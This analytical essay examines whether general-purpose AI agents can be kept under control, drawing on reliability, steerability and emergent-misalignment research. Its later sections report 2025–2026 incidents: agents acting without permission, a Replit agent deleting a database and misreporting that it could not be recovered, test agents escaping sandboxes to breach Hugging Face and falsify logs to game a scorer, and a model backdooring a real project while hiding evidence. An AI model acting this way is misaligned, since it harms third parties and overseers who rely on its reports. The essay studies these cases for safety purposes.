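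Review also takes time. If the clerk spends three minutes on each request, approving ten a day takes half an hour, but approving all 100 would take five hours and use up much of the time the agent saved. The 24-hour hold takes less staff time, but customers wait longer for their money. A manager looking for savings will probably notice the staff time and delays before the accidents that the controls prevented, and may raise the $50 threshold to $100, then to $200.

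### When the product itself is general

The shoe shop could set firm limits because it knew what the agent was for, but it gave up most of the model's generality to do so. The agent still interprets any message a customer might write, but it can do very few things in response. This answers the fourth premise for a refund agent, and probably for a large share of what businesses want from AI.

It is harder for product design to keep an agent within bounds when the agent is sold as able to do anything a person can do at a computer. Its maker can't write a useful list of hazards for each task, because customers will invent the tasks. The best hope for controlling such an agent by design is to restrict kinds of action. For example, the maker can require the agent to ask before it pays someone, deletes a file or sends a message. That rule applies whatever the reason for the action, just as the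 switches on a hedge trimmer stop the blade whatever the reason for reaching towards it.

Such a rule works only if the surrounding software can recognise the action. This is easy if the agent must use a separate payment tool, but much harder if it controls a web browser, where buying a sofa and closing a pop-up are both mouse clicks, or if it can write and run its own programs. The software must then work out what each click or line of code will do, which again depends on judgement. The limits also have to be set up correctly, and AI companies themselves have failed to do this in some security tests.

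Products also tend to become more general after launch. If refunds go well, the shoe shop may let the agent change delivery addresses, then offer discounts, then negotiate with suppliers. Once the agent can change addresses, a thief could use it to redirect somebody else's order, which the refund controls were not designed to prevent. A manufacturer would have to redesign and retest a hedge trimmer to turn it into a chainsaw. The shop can make a comparable change in an afternoon by connecting another tool and adding a sentence to the prompt, and nothing forces it to review the list of hazards first.

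## How predictable and steerable general-purpose AI has proved in tests

The shoe shop could skip that review if experiments showed that its agent behaved as predictably with ten tools as with two. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, a 2022 paper by researchers at Anthropic, argued that developers could forecast how much better a bigger model would predict text overall, but not which particular skills it would gain. Models mostly wrote text then. Now that they also act, researchers have begun to test whether an agent that can do a job will do it the same way twice, and whether it changes only what someone asked it to change.

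### The same task five times

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of agents built on 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The team includes Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect people to keep AI under control, so the unflattering results don't come from researchers trying to show that AI is uncontrollable.

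The agents worked on two sets of tasks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 open-ended problems that require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service desk, where the agent talks to a simulated customer and uses a fixed set of tools to change bookings or issue refunds. The team used only 26 of the original 50 τ-bench tasks because the other 24 contained errors such as wrong answer keys.

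Each agent tried every task five times. Where a model allowed it, the team turned off the setting that deliberately adds randomness to its output. They also reworded the instructions, made tools fail, changed the format of the data and asked each agent how confident it was. From all this they calculated twelve measures:

| Property | What the measures record |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take those actions in the same order, and cost about the same |
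| Robustness | How much accuracy survives tool failures, changes in data formats, and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, whether it is more confident about the tasks it gets right, and a score that combines the two |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks set rules, and how serious the violations are |

"Predictability" in this table covers only the agent's forecasts of its own success. Consistency and robustness matter just as much for knowing beforehand what an agent will do.

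If an agent succeeds at a task in a share p of its runs, its score for consistent outcomes on that task is (2p − 1)². An agent that always succeeds scores 1, and so does one that always fails, while one that succeeds half the time scores 0. An agent that succeeds in four of five runs scores only (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.6² = 0.36, even though it usually works. With three successes in five, the score is 0.04.

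This measure can distinguish agents that have the same accuracy on an ordinary test. Suppose two agents are both right 60% of the time. One solves the same 60 tasks out of 100 on every run, and scores 1. The other solves each of the 100 tasks in three runs out of five, and scores 0.04. A manager can give the first agent only the tasks it reliably solves, but can't do this with the second because it solves no task reliably.

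Accuracy rose steadily over the two years of releases, but reliability, averaged over the first three properties, improved much less, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and almost none on GAIA. Outcome consistency was low for every model, so agents often failed at tasks they had already shown they could do. They tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. The newest models broke fewer rules than earlier ones, and their confidence was closer to their real success rate. On the airline tasks, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

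Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model can solve a problem in more ways, so its behavior can vary more. This is close to what follows from the generality argument, but size isn't the same as generality, since the small models can also do many kinds of tasks. A weak model can also look consistent by failing every time.

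*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) studies the same issue by splitting a model's errors into bias (being wrong in the same way each time) and variance (being wrong in different ways). If an assistant always books the smallest meeting room, its manager can fix this bias with one instruction, but no single instruction will fix an assistant that books a different unsuitable room every week. In an artificial test environment, variance came to account for most of the error as models grew. The paper compares such failures to industrial accidents rather than to the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

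### Does breadth explain the gap?

The gap between the airline desk and the open web is consistent with the generality argument. Rabanser and colleagues think the more structured airline tasks may allow more consistent behaviour. But they caution that other differences between the benchmarks, such as difficulty or how the team ran the tests, may also explain the gap. The software around the model also differed, and 26 tasks is a small sample.

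The experiment gave the same general-purpose models both narrow and broad jobs, and it included no narrow AI. If structure explains the result, that would mean a general model becomes more reliable when its surroundings leave it fewer options, which would support product designers at least as much as their critics.

The test with reworded instructions gives the best hint of how this could work. On the airline tasks, most of the leading models handled reworded requests well. On GAIA, rewording sharply reduced the accuracy of several models. Rabanser and colleagues reason that an airline agent that slightly misreads a request still has only a few actions to choose from, whereas an agent on the open web may start a different search and get further from the answer with each step.

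But agents' confidence matched their success rate noticeably better on GAIA than on the structured airline tasks, where they were badly overconfident. For most agents, confidence on the airline tasks was almost useless for telling successes from failures. Newer models had improved at this on the airline tasks but not on GAIA. The narrower job seems to have made behaviour more repeatable without making individual failures easier to foresee.

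Breadth also limits what any such score can mean. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) write in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a claim of reliability requires a definition of failure, stated conditions of use, and evidence from the exact configuration that people will use. If someone changes the model, the prompt or a tool, engineers have to retest whatever the change affects. Engineers also can't calculate how often a system will fail in use without some idea of what it will face. Rabanser and colleagues accept that they can't yet give a reliability figure in the classical sense, because an agent may encounter web pages, tools and instructions that nobody listed when designing it.

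This is the generality argument's third premise as a measurement problem, and it is more serious for some products than others. The shoe shop can estimate a failure rate for its refund agent because next month's refund requests will probably resemble last month's, but the company with the office assistant has no similar basis for estimating how often the assistant will fail at "whatever depends on it".

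### Narrow training with broad effects

Retraining a general model on one task can change how it behaves on others. Developers and their customers often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further, usually on examples of a particular task. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's model GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for computer code, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves and argued for eradicating humanity, according to Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning on secure code didn't produce it.

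Only a minority of answers were misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the best-known figure, 20% of answers, comes from eight questions that Betley's team picked because they produced interesting behaviour. On 48 questions the team had fixed in advance, the figure was 6%.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI then found, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, that other kinds of bad training data had the same effect as insecure code. They fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on bad advice about health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and other subjects, and each set of advice made the model misbehave on unrelated questions. After training on bad car advice, for example, it suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misbehaviour than obviously wrong advice.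 The effect also appeared when the team rewarded a model for wrong answers instead of training it on bad examples.

This kind of surprise needs a general system, since a chess program trained on bad moves would only play bad chess.

Wang and colleagues attribute the effect to the characters a model learns to imitate. The text used to train language models contains many villains, liars and sarcastic advisers. A model trained to give bad car advice can do so by playing such a character more often, but the character also behaves badly on unrelated subjects. To test this idea, the team used a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into 2.1 million patterns, and looked for those that had become stronger after the retraining. The most influential one normally responds to toxic speech by morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the ordinary GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made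 the retrained models behave better. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found related patterns in four openly available models and traced them to web pages about villains and domination. A second process also seems to be involved. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that some other patterns weaken during the retraining, and that strengthening them again can restore good behaviour.

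Some other researchers think the model infers a bad intention behind the examples, while others, including Schreiber and Goldstein, blame the training process itself. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models during fine-tuning and found that, on average, a model had learned 93% of the insecure-code task before it began to misbehave elsewhere. In five of seven cases, they could have avoided the problem by stopping early and still kept at least 90% of the skill. But when they trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became misaligned, and stopping early enough to prevent it always meant losing more than a tenth of the skill. That may be partly because a test about harming people is close in subject to reckless medical advice.

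### How common the effect is

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the original result in GPT-4o, but only two of the 12 open models they trained on insecure code became misaligned in both training runs. Larger models were more susceptible, and those two each had more than 200 billion parameters. Domingues and colleagues trained eight open models on 13 datasets and found no clear link between size and susceptibility. A model with 14 billion parameters changed the most and one with 27 billion hardly changed, though the training method may have been applied to too little of the 27-billion-parameter model to affect it. None of the eight had more than 70 billion parameters, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

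Some of the measured misalignment may come from disturbing the model in any way. *Position* (2026), a critique of this research, reports that fine-tuning on harmless data about aesthetic preferences still produced misaligned answers 5.88% of the time, about the same as Betley's figure for the questions fixed in advance. The highest rates are harder to explain this way. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), risky financial data raised one large model's rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%.

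The spread of bad behaviour is also partly predictable. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could help predict which questions it would answer badly afterwards. But developers can use this only for questions they have thought of.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that models retrained on a mix of insecure code and examples of good behaviour looked fine on the standard questions, but gave misaligned answers again when the prompt resembled a coding job. These answers became more frequent as the share of insecure code rose. So a general model can pass a test in one setting and fail the same test in another. A tester who knew about the insecure code would know which setting to try, but a customer who bought the finished model probably wouldn't.

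These findings all concern retraining, so they don't mean that a fixed model will turn malicious in the middle of a job. The damage is also easy to undo. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on just 120 examples of secure code, which cut the share of misaligned answers to 0.1%.

### When good behaviour spreads

The effects of good training, like those of bad training, may spread across domains. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) added a small amount of material to a model's training that rewarded traits such as honesty, admitting uncertainty and accepting correction. The model did better on 44 of 53 tests, including tests of deception and of cheating to earn a reward, than a model that had the same amount of training without this material.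 When the added material consisted only of conversations about health, the model still improved in other areas.

If training in some situations shapes behaviour in the rest, developers may not need a complete list of situations. The lack of such a list would then be a less serious obstacle than the generality argument implies. The evidence comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in the result, and improvement on most tests doesn't show what the model will do in a particular new case. Still, the evidence counts against the assumption that wider scope can only make a system harder to control.

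Jagadeesh and colleagues also found that the training made the model less responsive to harmful instructions than the comparison model, while both responded equally well to instructions to give helpful health answers. Most people would welcome this change, but it gives the developer more control over the model and some users less.

### Asking for one change and getting two

Researchers use "steerability" for how closely a system's output follows a requested change, and some also measure changes that weren't requested. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, asked language models to rewrite news articles, social media posts, passages from novels and plot summaries. They used simple formulas, rather than another AI's judgment, to score each text from 0 to 1 on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. Each request named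 three of the four attributes, and the fourth was supposed to stay the same.

The method separates two kinds of error. Suppose an editor wants to raise a leaflet's reading difficulty from 0.4 to 0.8 while keeping its formality at 0.4. If the model returns a text that scores 0.7 on both scales, the difficulty is 0.1 below the target, and the formality has risen by 0.3 when it should have stayed the same.

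1. The model made 0.3 of the requested 0.4 change in difficulty, so it fell short by 0.1. Its miscalibration is 0.1 ÷ 0.4 = 0.25.
2. It also moved 0.3 in a direction nobody asked for. The total distance it moved is √(0.3² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.42, so its side-effect score is 0.3 ÷ 0.42 ≈ 0.71.

Larger models were better calibrated. Typical miscalibration fell from 0.667 in the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 to 0.455 in the 70-billion-parameter version. Side effects were hardly smaller in larger or newer models. The best model's typical side-effect score was 0.718, about the same as for the leaflet, which means its output moved roughly as far in unrequested directions as in the requested one. Some of the unrequested movement came from changing the three requested attributes in the wrong proportions.

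The side effects followed a pattern in which harder texts also became more formal, as they often are in human writing. Models did worst when a request went against this pattern, for example by asking for a text that was harder but less formal. More detailed instructions didn't solve the problem. Choosing the best of many attempts helped, but it takes a lot of computation. Chang and colleagues also trained a small model on a simpler version of the task with only two attributes. Its overall error fell from 0.300 to 0.119, but its side effects stayed about the same, at 0.147 before training and 0.160 after. The side-effect figure from before training is slightly too favorable, because in 13% of cases the model had simply copied the original text, which has no side effects.

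The result shows that making a requested change and leaving everything else alone are separate abilities, though people easily confuse them. The office assistant that paid a disputed invoice was good at making the requested change but bad at leaving everything else alone. However, the models in this test are well behind the best ones of late 2026, an overly formal leaflet is not a serious failure, and a person asked to make a text harder might well make it more formal too.

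### Whether understanding makes a system easier to direct

There is a good case that generality makes AI easier to steer. An ordinary program accepts only the commands its designers built in, so a shop that wants a new rule needs a programmer. A general-purpose system can take the rule in plain English, and the better it understands language and the world, the less its user has to spell out. For example, a passenger who asks a self-driving car to get to the airport fast benefits if the car understands that people usually go there to catch flights.

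Several results from 2026 support this. *The Instruction Gap* (2026) counted how often 13 models broke instructions while answering questions from company documents. GPT-5 broke the fewest, 660, while the older reasoning model DeepSeek R1 broke 1,061. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 1,202 when it answered directly and 1,094 when it reasoned first. That is only 9% fewer, but the comparison is cleaner because both counts come from the same model.

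Training a model to follow one kind of instruction can also help it follow other kinds. In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026), researchers trained a small model on about 900 examples with criteria written by experts. The share of criteria it met on new examples rose from 57.9% to 73.4%, and its scores on two outside tests rose by 8.4 and 10.1 percentage points. On one of these tests, which involves long conversations, its score for sticking to earlier instructions rose from 23.6% to 45.7%, so it still lost track of them more often than not. The researchers did only one training run, so the exact gains may not repeat.

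However, a model can be good at a task and still be bad at following instructions about it. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) describes an earlier test in which models had to solve mathematical problems while obeying extra constraints. Models that reasoned better did not necessarily follow the constraints better, and some solved the problem but broke the constraint. Instructions to solve a problem and to stay within a limit can conflict, and training that rewards correct answers encourages a model to favour solving the problem.

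Agents show a similar gap. *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (2026) tested agents with and without written guidance. With guidance, they often reached the goal more than 90% of the time, so that score hardly distinguished the models. But several scored 20 to 30 points below the strongest models on following instructions. The best models did well on both, which suggests that the gap isn't inevitable. With a weaker model, someone who checks only whether the job got done could easily miss that the agent had ignored some instructions.

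## What AI agents have done beyond their instructions, and what the cases show

An ignored instruction matters more when the agent has access to someone's credit card or customer database. In 2025, agents with such access caused trouble for a few users by ignoring instructions. In 2026, much more capable agents broke into outside companies' systems during tests run by the agents' developers.

### An egg order and a deleted database

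In February 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at *The Washington Post*, asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find cheap eggs available for delivery. Operator, which uses a web browser on a person's behalf, bought a dozen for $31.43. It was supposed to ask before buying anything, but Fowler found out only after the order had gone through. OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguard had failed and said it would improve it.

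That July the investor Jason Lemkin was building a business application with an agent from the software company Replit. He had told it to change nothing without his permission. The agent deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, and then wrongly told him he couldn't restore it. Lemkin tried anyway and got the data back. Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones, so an agent working on a program would no longer reach customers' data.

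In both cases, the boundary was a rule the agent itself had to follow. Replit's remedy was a limit that holds whatever the agent does, like the cap on the shoe shop's refunds. The agent's false report was arguably worse than the deletion, because a more trusting user would have given up on data that could still be recovered.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI tested how well several of its models could hack. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent is given a piece of software and must exploit a weakness in the software to retrieve a hidden text called a flag. The agents ran in sandboxes with no internet access and were supposed to work separately. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards that its public products use, to measure the models' full ability.

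According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some tasks may have no solution. Agents that got stuck rarely gave up. They found a way to leave each other messages in an internal service meant for installing software, and then to reach the internet through it. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on this message board and more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to try to learn how the test was scored.

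The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they also broke into OpenAI's research systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. None of this improved their scores. Most already had the right flag through a shortcut, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it, which OpenAI's version did not do.

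People had several chances to stop this sooner. The dates come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident:

- **Late May.** An internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet.
- **27 June.** A monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it.
- **5 July.** The agents' activity had crashed the software service, so OpenAI took it offline and repaired it. Tests resumed two days later.
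- **8 July.** Agents built a new message board and regained access to the internet.
- **19 July.** Another alert led OpenAI to start stopping the runs. The next day it connected them with a break-in that Hugging Face had already made public.

OpenAI then locked away the weights of the model mainly responsible and delayed its biggest training runs. Unlike the operators Wiener worried about, who get no signal until it is too late, OpenAI's staff got several signals, but the people in charge of the response in early July didn't realise the agents were working together. The independent investigators can't confirm this part of the account. They spent six days at OpenAI and studied the agents' behaviour, mostly between 7 and 13 July, and OpenAI's own detection work was outside their remit.

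### Tests that reached real companies

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of about 141,000 test runs and found three cases in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations. It found a fourth in August, and a search of 481 million records found nothing else as serious. In each case, Claude was doing a hacking exercise against a fictional target. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. The instructions also didn't say which systems it was allowed to attack.

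In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes the four cases:

| Model | What it did | How it treated the evidence that the systems were real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database | Kept writing that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it wasn't |
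| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared the fictional target's name, copied user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| An internal research model | Broke into accounts unconnected with the test | Concluded at first that it was on a copy of the whole internet, then realised its mistake and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in the same depth |

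Anthropic discovered all of this afterwards. The Opus 4.6 case dated from January, so nobody noticed it for about seven months. The research model did stop its attack, but that may have been luck, because it usually kept attacking when Anthropic reran it from various points in the record.

Google and Meta had similar cases. In May, Google's model Gemini got into the systems of three companies during tests run by Irregular, the security firm whose tests were also involved in Anthropic's first three incidents. According to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*, Gemini guessed a password at a real company with the same name as a fictional one. It got into the other two companies' systems with login details it found in public online records.

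Google said Gemini stopped each time. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) adds that Google saw no sign of the model acting against its training, and saw no need to announce the matter because its safety checks had worked. That description is generous, because the checks worked only after the model was inside somebody else's system. Meta said its own case involved neither an escape from a secure test environment nor an advanced attack.

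### A stranger who read the code

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave its agents internet access and asked them to extract protected information from a simulated company network. Out-Law, a legal news service, notes that AISI hadn't explicitly told the agents what they were forbidden to do online.

One agent running Mythos 5 spent 34 hours trying to slip malicious code into a real open-source project. It had wrongly concluded that an automatic update would carry the code into the simulated network. When a bystander warned publicly that the code was malicious, the agent denied it, rewrote the project's submission history to remove the evidence, and used a second account to vouch for its own work, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). The project's maintainer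 rejected the code anyway, and AISI ended the tests once it detected the activity.

AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 test runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Most belonged to a few connected chains of events, so they weren't 19 separate attacks. AISI knows of no resulting harm. But the attack on the project failed because somebody outside the test read the code carefully, which nobody had planned as a safeguard.

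### Could anyone have foreseen it?

People who make the generality argument can say they predicted this, because the agents met situations nobody had listed and responded in ways nobody had foreseen. Anthropic admits that it had never tested Claude on an exercise that looked partly real and partly simulated and could not be solved within bounds. It thinks other gaps probably remain.

The agents' range of abilities also affected how far the attacks went. Mythos 5 needed an email address to publish its software package. It looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, failed, and then found a free email provider that the package site accepted. A program that could only exploit software flaws probably would not have got past the registration form. The agent in the UK test also had to write plausible messages to strangers.

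But these systems had been told to hack, so it isn't very surprising that they hacked something. Researchers have also known for at least a decade that AI systems cheat on tests if cheating raises their score, which is known as reward hacking. OpenAI's later review found that one of the models involved had tried more often, as its training went on, to search for hidden files and probe the limits of the test environment. So there were good clues about the kind of thing that might happen, which matters more for control than foreseeing each step.

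Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is asking Claude to carry out a cyberattack. OpenAI's records are less reassuring about its own models, because the earlier message board grew out of ordinary training tasks in May. An agent that had to complete a spreadsheet couldn't open some linked files, so it tried to break into the software service to get them. A few days later, another agent left a note there asking for a missing protein file. Because neither task had anything to do with hacking, these incidents are better evidence for the generality argument than the attack on Hugging Face, even though they did much less damage.

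### Were the boundaries at fault?

A product-safety engineer would first examine the boundaries meant to contain the agents. Ross McKerchar, a security executive at Sophos, called the Hugging Face breach more of a containment story than an attacker story, and in *When AI doesn't know the target is real* he sees the same problem in Anthropic's cases. Irregular confirmed that Google's breaches stemmed from the same issue that had affected other developers. One fault in one firm's tests therefore explains a good deal of what looked like a widespread problem among AI models.

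This view is also the most useful in practice because it shows what to fix. Anthropic believes its incidents wouldn't have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. It also found that the filters on its public model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three main attacks. These companies' customers use products with such safeguards, so the tests make ordinary use look more dangerous than it probably is.

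But OpenAI's boundary was closed, and its agents broke through it using a previously unknown flaw. When OpenAI repaired the service, agents found another way through within days. A developer whose agents search for gaps has to assume they will eventually find one, whereas a hedge trimmer's manufacturer can treat a guard as finished once it passes its tests, because the blade never works its way around the guard.

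The boundary also doesn't explain why models behaved so differently behind the same one. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the British incident from one point in the record, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the runs and three other models did so in 0% to 13%. A misconfiguration gives a model the opportunity to attack strangers, but what the model then does depends on how its developer trained it.

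Anthropic changed its mind about how to interpret its incidents. In July it called them closer to operational failures, because Claude had kept writing that the internet was simulated. According to a critic quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, it also told Congress in a letter that they were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and later walked the letter back. By September the company had concluded that it shouldn't have inferred what Claude believed from what Claude wrote.

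Researchers edited the record of the Mythos 5 incident to make the systems look more obviously real, then let the model continue from there. It wrote more about possible harm but kept attacking, and it stopped only when the evidence that the systems were real was unmistakable. Opus 4.7 was easier to correct. It was much less likely to go ahead when there were hints that nobody had authorised the attack.

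Anthropic now blames the models' biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and their recklessness in pursuit of a task. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models always wrote first, correctly, that they were in a simulation, so it is hard to tell how they would behave on the real internet.

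Biased reasoning can also weaken the safeguards. Anthropic tried new monitors that check a model's written reasoning after a run. They missed the Mythos 5 attack because they relied on the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

### Were the systems not general enough?

Archer and Suhendra (2026) argue in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* that generality is a reason to doubt the fear of rogue AI. They think the fear is contradictory because it assumes a system intelligent enough to do anything yet too obtuse to notice that its orders have become absurd. A chess engine can play without judging whether a game is worth winning, but people act in an open world, where a sensible person whose plan keeps failing reconsiders whether it still makes sense.

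Archer and Suhendra argue that language models are "plot extenders", which carry a story forward from whatever came before and can't find the story itself absurd. On this account, the Hugging Face agents had reached the limits of their generality and were not rebelling.

This fits the agents' persistence very well. Hundreds of them spent days attacking a company to satisfy a check that didn't exist, even though many had already judged their tasks impossible. A human tester would have told the manager that the exercise was broken. It also fits the behavior of Opus 4.7, which almost never questioned whether having the right name made a real company a legitimate target.

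It fits less well with what some agents wrote. One wrote that it shouldn't do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and paused until another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical, but joined because they expected it to help their "peers". Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other developers.

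So the models could often raise the right objection, but doing so didn't reliably change what they did. Archer and Suhendra could reply that writing down a doubt isn't the same as taking responsibility for a plan. That may be true, but then it's hard to say what a model would have to do to prove them wrong. People also carry out plans they know are wrong, and nobody concludes from this that they lack general intelligence.

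Their disagreement with the generality argument is partly about the meaning of "general". They use it for the ability to question one's own plans, while the generality argument is about the range of tasks a system can do. A system could do a wide range of tasks with little ability to question its plans, and the generality argument is a warning about just that kind of system. It's also unclear that an AI able to question its orders would be easier to control, because it might question an order to stop.

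### How much the wider evidence adds

The 2026 cases come from unusual tests, often with safeguards off, and the companies that ran the tests supplied most of the information. Researchers had also been testing for dangerous behaviour under more controlled conditions. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 such studies in October 2026, looking for eight properties that could contribute to loss of control. Three of the reviewers separately rated each study on whether it measured what it claimed to, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would hold outside the experiment. They settled differences by majority vote.

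They judged loss of control "weakly plausible". The rating describes the quality and direction of the evidence, so it doesn't mean that loss of control is unlikely. Six of the eight properties, including deception, reward hacking and self-preservation, got the same rating. The evidence leaned slightly against models having situational awareness, which is knowledge of what they are and where they are running. The two studies of whether AI can copy itself to other computers gave opposing evidence.

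No study scored well on whether its results would hold in the real world. A model that deceives people in an artificial test may be pursuing a goal, or it may be following a pattern that the test's instructions suggested. Uuk and colleagues also note that they chose studies partly for their influence, which favours striking results, and that the models dated from mid-2025 or earlier.

They suspect that researchers can't responsibly get realistic evidence about the most dangerous properties, because that would mean letting an AI loose on real people. In the summer of 2026 several organisations did this by accident. The review's two studies of reward hacking hadn't established whether it emerges in natural conditions, but OpenAI now says that attempts to cheat were a main cause of the Hugging Face breach. The evidence on reward hacking is now considerably stronger than the review's rating suggests.

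The incidents provide less evidence about self-preservation. Uuk and colleagues worry mainly about systems that seek power and resist correction. In its four cases, Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned task and no attempt to evade oversight. But OpenAI's agents looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and Wijk and colleagues found small successful alterations in roughly 7% of the records they examined. In the cases they saw, the agents said they were trying to fool the automatic scorer, not people. But people rely on the same records to find out what an agent did, so the motive makes little difference to reviewers.

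The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control more strictly, as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Published in February, before the summer's incidents, it concluded that existing systems lacked the abilities for this but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. The incidents don't overturn that conclusion, because OpenAI and AISI could end the runs once they decided to. But they show that agents could by then break out of a sandbox and, in their hundreds, organise an attack. The report also warned that models were getting better at telling tests from real use. Several of the summer's models, however, mistook real companies for part of a test, or at least wrote as if they had.

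In its August risk report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, reviewed that claim in October. Its best guess was that the risk of catastrophe had been low as of July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called the company's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the same methods would detect a higher risk. Every developer is also trying to make its models more capable, so limited ability is a poor protection to depend on.
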